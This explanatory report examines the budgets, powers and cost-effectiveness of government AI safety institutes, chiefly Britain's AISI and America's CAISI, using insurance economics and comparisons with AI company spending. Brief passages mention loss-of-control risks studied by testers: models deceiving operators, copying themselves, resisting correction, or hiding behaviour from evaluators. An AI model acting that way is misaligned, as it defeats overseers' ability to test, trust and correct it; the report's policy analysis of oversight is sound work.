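# Budgets and cost-effectiveness of government AI safety institutes as risk insurance

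## What do government AI safety institutes do, and in what sense are they insurance?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence models and researches their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union soon had comparable bodies, though not always under that name. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

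Government AI safety institutes are small. The AI Security Institute, one of the biggest, says it has just over a hundred technical staff. Annual budgets range from roughly ten million to a hundred million dollars. This spending looks much like an insurance premium, a modest, regular sum set against a very large loss that may never come. The likeness is only partial, and the differences matter for judging whether the money is well spent.

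### Origins

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce that year and in November hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where he announced that a permanent institute would continue the taskforce's work.

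The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding document, sets out AISI's mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI was originally part of that department. In July 2026, Andy Burnham's government divided the department's functions among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

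### What the institutes do

Most of the institutes' work involves evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The institutes chiefly test frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, often before public release. The British founding paper named four subjects: abilities that would help someone commit a cyberattack or make a weapon, harms to society such as manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, which covers models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist correction. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wanted the state to run its own tests because outsiders cannot verify the results when companies test their own models, and because tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

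In a recent example of the institutes' work, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with that of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use figures like these to estimate how long the country has before a dangerous ability is available to everyone.

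The institutes also research remedies, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives outside scientists grants to do the same. Its research subjects include alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend), control (overseeing systems that may not be fully aligned) and the resilience of society as AI spreads through critical sectors. It gives away much of its testing software, including a toolkit called Inspect, so that other researchers can build on it.

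The institutes also advise ministers. At the end of November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister, and the government published their letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026), the directors wrote that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain, and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the day it was published. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. It is hard to tell from outside how much of this he would have done without the letter.

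The institutes also work on technical standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, found that Japan and the United States were developing light-touch procedures, while the EU was writing standards that feed into regulation. Britain is now taking up standards too, and AISI will publish details of proposed international ones before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

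### What most of them cannot do

Most institutes cannot license a model, block its release or compel a company to hand it over. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology designed AISI this way: the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. IAPS found that the American and Japanese institutes also lack regulatory powers. The exception is the EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank CFG, argued that the Office is not really an AI safety institute, partly because of this enforcement role.

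AISI depends on goodwill for access to new models, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic did not give it a leading one, the new Mythos 5.1. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI. Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, offered a partial explanation: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. By mid-October the administration had dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British government had no legal means of affecting the outcome at any point in the roughly five weeks between AISI losing access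 and regaining the prospect of it.

The American position is less clear. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make companies submit models for vetting and should build on CAISI's voluntary agreements. By August the government had a framework that it called voluntary and declined to publish. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only. If that is right, the US government has something close to a power to block models, but that power comes from the administration as a whole, and CAISI's tests at most inform how it is used.

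### Why "insurance" is an analogy

An insurer collects premiums and pays claims, but no AI safety institute pays anyone after a disaster. *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes market insurance from two kinds of spending that more exactly describe what an institute might do. Market insurance is a contract under which somebody else pays when the loss occurs, such as a household fire policy. Self-protection is spending that makes a loss less likely, such as replacing old wiring. Self-insurance is spending that makes a loss smaller if it happens, such as buying a fire extinguisher for the kitchen.

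Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied these ideas to whole countries, for which market insurance is usually unavailable. In their simplest model a country has income Y, suffers a loss L in a bad year, and has a good year with probability p. Its expected welfare is

W = p × U(Y) + (1 − p) × U(Y − L)

where U measures how much good a given income does. Each extra unit of income does less good than the one before, so a large loss hurts more than in proportion to its size. Self-protection raises p. Self-insurance shrinks L. The country has to pay for both out of Y.

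Ihori and McGuire use the example of an island that floods every other year without dikes, every sixth year with six-foot dikes, and every eleventh year with fifteen-foot dikes. The islanders can also store food. To have 100 pounds ready for a flood year, they must save all 100 pounds in the one dry year between floods if they have no dikes, 20 pounds in each of five dry years with six-foot dikes, or 10 pounds in each of ten dry years with fifteen-foot dikes. Protection therefore makes self-insurance easier, but a government that runs the two separately can easily miss this. Suppose the islanders store enough food to make a flood year as comfortable as a dry one. An official in charge of dikes who treats the amount they must save each dry year as fixed will see no gain from fewer floods and will stop building. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to spend too much on reducing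 the damage from losses and too little on making losses less likely. This result comes from a stylised model, not real budgets, but it is a reason to consider the testing of AI models and the defences against AI-enabled attacks together.

An institute's work can support either self-protection or self-insurance. If testers find a hole in a model's safeguards and the company closes it before release, that is self-protection. If a warning about hacking ability leads hospitals to keep better backups, that is self-insurance, because an attack may still come but will do less damage. In both cases the institute identifies the risk and someone else has to act on it.

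A third kind of benefit, which fits neither heading well, is that the institute keeps a government able to act later. It is like the survey a house buyer pays for before signing. The survey gives the buyer a chance to walk away in time, though it doesn't repair the roof, and the fee is spent even if the roof is sound. Similarly, a government with its own experts and test results can use them when it has to decide whether to legislate or whether to believe a company's assurances, while a government without them would have to begin hiring in the middle of the emergency.

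The analogy with an insurance premium is weakest on certainty. A policyholder whose house burns down is compensated, but a household that replaced its wiring and has a fire anyway loses both the house and the money it spent on the electrician. Self-protection always carries that risk. Compensation, however, is little use for some losses. The economists Cook and Graham studied irreplaceable things, those with no perfect substitute on any market, because the standard theory of insurance and protection had left them out. Mass deaths or a lasting loss of control over AI would be losses of this kind, for which money can buy little besides prevention.

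### The vocabulary of costs and benefits

Judging whether such prevention is worth its price requires a few terms. The examples below use an invented country with a 0.1% chance each year of a $10 billion disaster, and an invented $4 million-a-year programme to prevent it.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The probability of a loss multiplied by its size | 0.1% of $10 billion is $10 million a year |
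| Value of a statistical life | The sum a government uses to value preventing one expected death | If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million |
| Break-even risk reduction | The fall in probability at which a programme's expected benefit equals its cost | $4 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.04 percentage points, a fall from 0.10% to 0.06% |
| Average and marginal cost | Cost per unit of risk reduction over the whole programme, and for the next unit alone | The first $2 million cuts the risk by 0.03 points and the second by 0.01, so 0.01 points cost $1 million on average and $2 million at the margin |
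| Counterfactual | What would have happened without the programme | The risk falls from 0.10% to 0.06% but would have reached 0.08% anyway, so the programme's own effect is 0.02 points |

In this country a cut of 0.01 points is worth $1 million a year. The programme as a whole therefore breaks even, with $4 million of benefit for $4 million of cost, but its second half returns only $1 million for $2 million. Someone deciding whether to found the programme and someone deciding whether to enlarge it could rightly reach different answers from the same figures. Both decisions also depend on how much of the fall in risk the programme caused. If half of it would have happened anyway, perhaps because companies were improving their own tests, the benefit is $2 million and the programme loses money overall.

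The value of a statistical life is used to calculate the size of the loss. At $10 million a life, a disaster that kills 900 people and destroys $1 billion of property is a $10 billion loss. Each year, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $10 million, but people who dislike risk would pay more than $10 million to eliminate the chance of the larger loss. The curve U in Ihori and McGuire's formula accounts for this preference.

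### The case for capacity as a hedge

This arithmetic requires a probability, which for advanced AI depends heavily on alignment difficulty (how hard it is to make such systems reliably do what their developers intend). Experts disagree widely about alignment difficulty, and one argument is that governments should therefore buy capacity first and settle on a policy afterwards.

The think tank CFG set out a version of this argument in 2024. A government that steers an uncertain technology towards a fixed goal early on may choose the wrong direction, but if it watches and responds instead, it may act too late. CFG preferred to start by watching while building the ability to switch quickly, and it saw the institutes as a way to build that ability. Britain's minister for AI made a related argument from history in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan,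 2026). Narayan said that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The parallel is imperfect because those inspectors were appointed to enforce existing laws, whereas AISI has the expertise but no law to enforce yet.

By this argument, a safety institute is a hedge because it would be useful whether alignment proves easy or hard. If alignment is easy, criminals and hostile states can still misuse well-behaved models, and an independent body still has to check that every developer uses the methods that work. If it is hard, governments will need early evidence that those methods are failing, and staff who can turn that evidence into a decision to slow down or intervene.

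This claim faces serious objections whether alignment is easy or hard. If it is easy, companies have commercial reasons to find and fix most faults themselves, so a public tester might add little. If it is hard, the tests may miss the most important faults. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded at the outset that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work. If a model hid its behaviour from testers and ministers relied on the clean result, that would be worse than having no result. Even if an institute did detect the danger, the government would still need the legal power and the willingness to act.

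To be testable, the claim should therefore be that an institute reduces expected losses by more than it costs, whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard. This would be false if alignment is easy and developers would have made the same fixes without the institute, or if alignment is hard and no company or minister would change course because of its findings.

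## How much money do the institutes receive?

Published figures for an institute's cost vary widely. Those for AISI alone include £60 million, £66 million, £69 million, £100 million, £120 million and £240 million. All are correct, but they cover different periods, and the government was more firmly committed to some than to others.

A minister announces funding, a department plans how to divide it between years, the legislature approves it, and the institute spends it. The figure can change at each stage. The British financial year runs from April to March, while the American fiscal year starts in October and is named after the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ended in September 2026.

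### Britain, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million ($134 million) for the taskforce that became AISI. This was start-up money not tied to a yearly rate, so it can't be compared directly with the annual budgets that followed. When ministers turned the taskforce into an institute that November, they promised to maintain its 2024/25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

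In October 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then AISI's parent department, published research budgets. DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million ($88 million) for 2025/26 and £60 million ($80 million) a year for the next four years (£240 million over those four years). The stated aim was to "maintain current operations".

The fall from £66 million to £60 million is a cash cut of 9%. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real-terms cut of 16%. Over the same years, DSIT planned to more than double the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, from £184 million to £400 million.

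AISI's budget for 2025/26 then rose slightly, to £69.0 million ($92 million), in DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, the revised budget that a department puts to Parliament late in the financial year. In May 2026 DSIT (2026) confirmed £60 million for 2026/27, which it described as £9.0 million, or 13%, below the previous year's final budget. The cut is 9% when measured against the first plan for 2025/26.

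None of these figures is a record of money spent. DSIT gave them to a parliamentary committee as background and noted that they were not a firm spending commitment. Parliament does not vote separately on AISI's budget, only on much larger blocks of departmental spending. DSIT had also reserved the right to move research money between years, and to take it from programmes that underspent or disappointed.

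The official series also has a gap, because DSIT recorded no research spending by AISI in 2024/25. It explained that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26", but AISI had by then existed for more than a year, so its earlier costs presumably sat under another heading. Taken at face value, the table suggests that Britain spent nothing on the institute in 2024/25 and £69 million the year after.

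### The extra £120 million

The planned cut did not last. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, the Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted this to $161 million, at about $1.34 to the pound. The money is for testing, research and technical standards.

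The Treasury's announcement gives no period for the £120 million. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), published on the day of the Budget, and *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026), published two days before it, don't give one either. The annual budget could therefore be anything from £90 million to £180 million. The table assumes equal yearly instalments on top of the £60 million already planned.

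| Period covered by the £120 million | Extra per year | AISI's budget in those years | Change from £69 million in 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million ($241 million) | +161% |
| Two years | £60 million | £120 million ($161 million) | +74% |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million ($134 million) | +45% |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million ($121 million) | +30% |

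The £120 million is probably a multi-year total. If it were a yearly sum, AISI would receive £180 million every year. In the same announcement, HM Treasury promised "£10 million per year" for research on how AI will change jobs, so its officials did write "per year" when they meant it. Stan also reported a multi-year total for a new AI Economics Institute, £23 million "over three years".

A four-year spread would have to begin in 2026/27, which was more than half over when the Chancellor, John Healey, presented the Budget. A three-year spread from April 2027 would fit the Budget's timing better and would bring AISI's funding to £100 million a year. This is a guess that can be checked only against the Treasury's year-by-year costings or AISI's next allocation.

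As long as all the new money arrives by March 2030, AISI will have £360 million over the four years from April 2026, an average of £90 million ($121 million) a year. That average is the safest figure for comparisons, although its budget in any one year may be well above or below it.

Even AISI's total budget for the later years could rise or fall at the next spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years at once. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) left the government's longer-term vision to that review and a ten-year plan. Healey (2026), in *Budget 2026 speech*, told Parliament that the review would take place in 2027. This time, the Cabinet Office would presumably negotiate AISI's budget.

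### The United States

CAISI, the American institute, has far less money. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement science and technical standards. CAISI started with about $10 million in fiscal 2024. The Biden administration asked for roughly $50 million for it and related AI work in fiscal 2025, but Congress largely kept spending at the previous year's levels and did not provide the increase.

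For fiscal 2026 Congress provided $55 million for AI work at NIST, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. The $55 million also pays for AI research and standards elsewhere in the agency. The $10 million is a maximum with no required minimum, so NIST can spend less on CAISI.

The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST as a whole. The $11.0 million figure is slightly above the ceiling Congress set for 2026, probably because the two figures count costs differently. The increase may buy less than it seems to, because an institute of this size relies on its parent agency for laboratories, administrators and specialists, and a smaller NIST would have fewer of them to share.

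The president's request of $28.0 million for CAISI is also only a proposal, and it should not count as CAISI's budget until it becomes law. House and Senate committees each amend and vote on a draft spending bill, and then both chambers must pass the same text and the president must sign it. Congress usually misses the October deadline and passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies at about the previous year's funding rate and generally bars them from starting anything new. Under such a resolution, CAISI would have roughly $10 million a year, regardless of the request.

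Some legislators would go further, and one draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI. An authorisation establishes a programme in law and often suggests how much to spend on it, but the Treasury cannot pay out any money until Congress passes a separate appropriation. The amount appropriated can be much smaller. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but it later appropriated about $9.1 billion.

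Authorised money can go unspent because different committees write authorisation and appropriation bills, and the appropriators work under an overall spending limit that the authorisers can ignore. CAISI's money has to come from the same spending bill that funds NIST, NASA and the Justice Department. Even without the full $100 million, the draft would help CAISI, because a future commerce secretary would find it harder to rename or close a body established by statute.

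### Other governments

Most of the other institutes started with less money than AISI. The figures below come from government announcements made when each institute was set up or first funded, and budgets may have changed since. Dollar amounts are approximate.

| Body | Sum announced | Period | Annual equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | C$50 million (2024) | Five years | C$10 million ($7 million) | Canadian government |
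| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | S$50 million (2022) | Five years, assumed | S$10 million ($8 million) | Singaporean government |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million (2025) | Four years, assumed | A$7.5 million ($5 million) | Australian government |
| EU AI Office | About €46.5 million (2024) | Start-up funding | No reliable annual figure | European Commission |

Singapore's S$50 million was for a digital trust research centre that the government designated as its AI safety institute two years later. Some of the money therefore paid for work that had little to do with testing frontier models. The EU AI Office also regulates AI and promotes European AI, so even a precise annual budget would overstate what the EU spends on the kind of work that AISI does.

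Japan and South Korea are harder to place in such a table because their institutes sit inside larger public bodies that supply part of what they need. A budget line for the institute alone would leave that part out. Japan's institute draws on several ministries and is housed in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which supports the country's software industry. South Korea's is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory.

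### How the figures mislead

The most common mistake is to quote a multi-year total as an annual budget. When the British government announced its spending plans in June 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that £240 million would go to AISI, without saying what period the money covered. A reader could mistake this for one year's funding and overstate the annual budget fourfold.

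The £240 million covers four years, which averages £60 million a year. The Treasury had set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital budgets for four, and the British government counts research as capital. A reader could mistakenly divide by three and get £80 million a year, because the same article opens with £1.2 billion for digital projects "over the next three years".

Grants also make the budgets harder to interpret. AISI had about a hundred technical staff, by DSIT's count, and its 2025/26 budget came to nearly £700,000 for each of them. Their salaries account for only part of that, and the rest has to cover other staff, computing, contractors and grants to outside researchers. Grants pay for research, but not for staff to test a model the week before its release, so an institute that gives away a third of its budget has less testing capacity than one with the same budget that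 spends it all in house.

Some grant money also comes from outside government. AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, started in 2025 with £15 million from public, corporate and charitable partners. Adding the whole fund to AISI's budget would count the government's share twice and treat the partners' contributions as public spending.

An institute's budget can understate its resources because it leaves out help in kind. AISI has priority use of public supercomputers that the government pays for under a different heading. Developers also give it access to models before release, which AISI could not buy if they refused. This help is hard to price because the supercomputers serve many other users and early access to a model has no market price.

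The October 2026 package also includes up to £200 million ($268 million) in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which are prepaid use of their AI systems. HM Treasury assigned these credits to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, rather than to AISI. They are easy to mistake for AISI funding because they appear in the same list of security measures as AISI's £120 million.

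The credits are not equivalent to cash either, since a laboratory can't pay a biologist with them. "Up to" again means the amount is a maximum. Their face value presumably reflects what the companies charge customers, and serving the same requests may cost the companies much less.

The rest of the package is easy to misread in the same way. Koopman put the total at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms, but only about two-thirds of that is for security.

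| Security measure in the October 2026 package | Sum announced |
|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million |
| Other biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, to defend against attacks with AI agents | £60 million |
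| National Agentic Security Unit, to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their controls | £40 million |
| Cyber security in hospitals, schools and local authorities | £24 million |

These come to £479 million ($642 million), of which AISI receives a quarter. The National Agentic Security Unit is the easiest to confuse with AISI, since both deal with AI systems that escape human control. Much of the spending outside AISI is self-insurance. It is part of what Britain spends on AI risk, but adding it to AISI's budget would make the institute look four times as expensive.

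A fair comparison between institutes uses operating budgets for a single year, taken at the same stage of approval in each country. It excludes related bodies and lists grants and in-kind support separately. Few governments publish enough detail for this, so small differences between countries mean little. The difference between Britain and the United States is too large for inconsistencies in the figures to explain.

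### Spending per person and as a share of the economy

Britain has about 70 million people and an annual national income (GDP) of roughly £3 trillion. The United States has about 340 million people and a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. The table uses these round numbers.

| Budget | Per person | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, £60 million (plan for 2026/27 before the extra money) | 86p ($1.15) | 0.002%, or £20 in every £1 million |
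| AISI, £90 million (four-year average with the extra money) | £1.29 ($1.72) | 0.003%, or £30 in every £1 million |
| CAISI, $10 million (ceiling for fiscal 2026) | 3 cents | 0.00003%, or 32 cents in every $1 million |
| CAISI, $28 million (request for fiscal 2027) | 8 cents | 0.00009%, or 90 cents in every $1 million |

Even before the October increase, Britain planned to spend about 40 times as much per person as the United States, and about 60 times as much relative to the size of its economy. If all $55 million of NIST's AI money were counted as safety spending, which would be a large overstatement, the United States would still spend only 16 cents a person, about a seventh of the British figure. Other American agencies also test models, particularly for nuclear and cyber risks, so total American spending is higher than CAISI's budget by an unknown amount.

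Spending per person is a good measure of the burden on each country's taxpayers, but total spending better reflects what an institute can do, because a thorough test of a frontier model costs about the same whether 70 million people pay for it or 340 million. The gap in total spending is smaller than the gap per person but still wide, at $80 million a year for AISI under the old plan compared with at most $10 million for CAISI.

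## How do the budgets compare with what AI companies spend?

The British and American institutes' budgets are much closer to each other than to the spending of the companies whose models they test. AISI's average budget of £90 million ($121 million) a year is about an eighth of the cost of training one frontier model, and about 1% of what Anthropic spends a year on computing for research. It is less than 0.02% of what four big technology companies are investing this year, largely in data centres.

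Testing a model costs far less than building one, so these ratios don't prove that the institutes are underfunded. Company spending matters to an institute mainly because it raises the cost of the staff and computing power that the institute also needs.

### What it costs to train one model

The leading American companies do not publish the cost of individual training runs, so any figure for 2026 is an estimate from indirect evidence. The best starting point is *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending. It covers the share of a company's research computing that goes into the final run, which produces the finished model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power ("compute") for research in 2024, but only about $500 million of it, 9.6%, went to the final runs of the models it released.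 For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of most of the Chinese runs by dividing the number of calculations the training took by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly rent of a chip, which they put at $1.50 to $3.00. The number of calculations per hour has to be adjusted down because chips run at perhaps 15% to 35% of full speed in the main phase of training. For example, renting 100,000 chips for seven months at $2 an hour each costs about $1 billion.

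The rent covers the chip, the building, the electricity and the owner's profit. It leaves out staff, small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never released. Those last three together took about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Applying these shares to 2026 requires a current figure for research compute. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in October, before selling shares to the public. It spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculated from the same filing that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending over that period did not go to serving paying customers. That comes to at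 least $6.5 billion in six months, or $13 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If half of that is for research, as in 2025, its research compute is about $25 billion.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute, 2026 | $13 billion | $25 billion |
| All final runs, at 9.6% of research compute | $1.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
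| All final runs, at 22.6% | $2.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| The largest run, if it takes half | $0.6–1.5 billion | $1.2–2.8 billion |

About $1 billion is therefore a reasonable figure for one frontier training run in 2026, but it could be as low as $0.6 billion or as high as $2.8 billion. The assumption that the largest run takes half of the total is a guess. The $13 billion may be too high because it includes free users and Anthropic's own everyday use of its models, which are not research. It may also be too low because it assumes that spending stayed level after June, but Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, more than in the previous six months (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026).

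An older projection gives a rough check. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. On that trend, a run costing $1 billion in 2027 would have cost about $420 million in 2026. The projection has therefore held up well, and may have been slightly low. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Cottier et al. spread the purchase price of the chips over their working life, which usually gives a lower cost than renting.

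Staff are the other large expense in developing a model. In February 2026 Epoch AI used press reports to break down Anthropic's $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. It therefore spent at most 71 cents on staff for every dollar of research compute.

### The ratios

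The largest of the three measures is capital spending, the money companies put into lasting assets such as data centres and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists the companies' own forecasts for 2026: $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The table uses the midpoint of the $720–740 billion total and, for CAISI, the $10 million ceiling for fiscal 2026.

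| Yardstick | Sum | AISI, $121 million a year | CAISI, $10 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier training run | $1 billion | 121 ÷ 1,000 = 12% | 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1% |
| Anthropic's research compute in 2026 | $13 billion | 121 ÷ 13,000 = 0.9% | 10 ÷ 13,000 = 0.08% |
| Capital spending by four companies in 2026 | $730 billion | 121 ÷ 730,000 = 0.017% | 10 ÷ 730,000 = 0.0014% |

AISI's percentages would be a third lower if its budget were the £60 million planned earlier. The first row is the least certain. AISI's budget is 20% of the cost of the cheapest plausible run and 4% of the cost of the most expensive plausible run.

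The capital spending row is the least useful comparison, though the most dramatic, because much of the money pays for ordinary cloud services and social media recommendation systems, which no AI safety institute would test. Epoch AI estimated that the five AI developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the world's total. A data centre also lasts for years, whereas an institute's budget covers one year. Adding AI developers' rental bills to this figure would count some spending twice, because Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from the cloud companies it already includes.

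All of these ratios go out of date quickly. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The taskforce's £100 million ($134 million) in 2023 was equal to 31% of Anthropic's compute spending that year, while AISI's $121 million a year is 0.3% of the current rate. The percentage fell by a factor of about a hundred almost entirely because Anthropic's spending grew.

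### What the companies spend on safety

Companies' own spending on safety would be a fairer comparison, but they disclose very little of it. The most specific public figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in the eight days from 13 to 20 July 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems carried out themselves used about 12% in the same period.

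If that week was typical, 6% of $13 billion is $780 million a year. The 6% probably applies to a smaller base, since the $13 billion includes free users. If research is only half of Anthropic's compute, about $9 billion at the first-half rate, the safety share is $540 million. Anthropic therefore seems to spend four to six times AISI's annual budget on safety compute alone.

That estimate rests on weak data. Gan notes that Anthropic relied on best-effort labels for the week, and that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It can't easily produce an audited figure from such records. The label "safety" is also hard to apply. Training a model to reliably follow instructions makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell, and a company that wants a good figure can count all of that work as safety. Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements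 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it also promised to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company. That would help if the evaluators could check the labels.

Less is known about spending on staff, because Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's pay from its other costs, let alone isolate the pay of its safety researchers. If safety research made up the same 6% of Anthropic's $2.9 billion in staff and other costs for 2025, it would come to about $170 million, nearly twice AISI's budget for 2025/26. The real share could be much higher or lower, because safety research may need more people and fewer chips than other research.

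Another difficulty is that a company's pledge can be a smaller share of its resources than it sounds. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to the problem of aligning AI systems much more capable than people. That is 5% of the 2023 stock a year. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. If its compute grew at that rate too, it would be 27 times as large by 2026, and a year's share of the pledge would be 5% ÷ 27, or about 0.2% of OpenAI's compute. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the work.

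No binding rule sets how much AI companies must spend on safety research. Six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, agreeing to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with independent auditors, but Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety research. He also cites a 2024 proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other scientists that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, which is more than five times Anthropic's 6%.

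Some of what companies pay for safety would not appear in any safety budget. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited access to new models while its safety measures caught up. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), so a delay that lost it 2% of one month's revenue would cost $113 million, nearly as much as AISI receives in a year. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is poor evidence of that willingness, since it is written to attract investors who may not want to hear about such costs.

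### Is training cost a sensible yardstick?

AI companies' spending is mostly a poor guide to how much an institute needs for testing, because the institute receives a finished model and does not have to repeat the experiments and training that produced it. The cost of testing depends on how many models there are, how many dangers the institute checks for, and how hard its staff must work to draw out everything a model can do, not on how much the company paid for its chips.

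Using the ratio as a target would also lead eventually to a budget that a testing body would struggle to spend usefully. To keep pace with a fourfold annual rise in Anthropic's compute spending, AISI's £90 million would have to grow to £360 million after one year and £5.8 billion after three.

The first of two better reasons to look at company spending is that more capable models tend to need more testing. An afternoon can be enough to test a model that answers questions about hacking, but testing one that can work on an attack for days takes days, and correspondingly more compute. Higher training costs are a rough sign that models will need more testing, though a direct measure of their abilities would be a better one.

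The other is research. Some of AISI's work on alignment and control involves training or altering models, and the cost of that does grow with the size of the model. The natural comparison is with the companies' safety research. On the estimates above, AISI's entire budget is 16% to 22% of what Anthropic alone spends on safety compute. An institute that small can't match the companies in every area of research, but it could still be worth having if it works on problems they neglect or checks claims that people wouldn't accept from the company selling the model.

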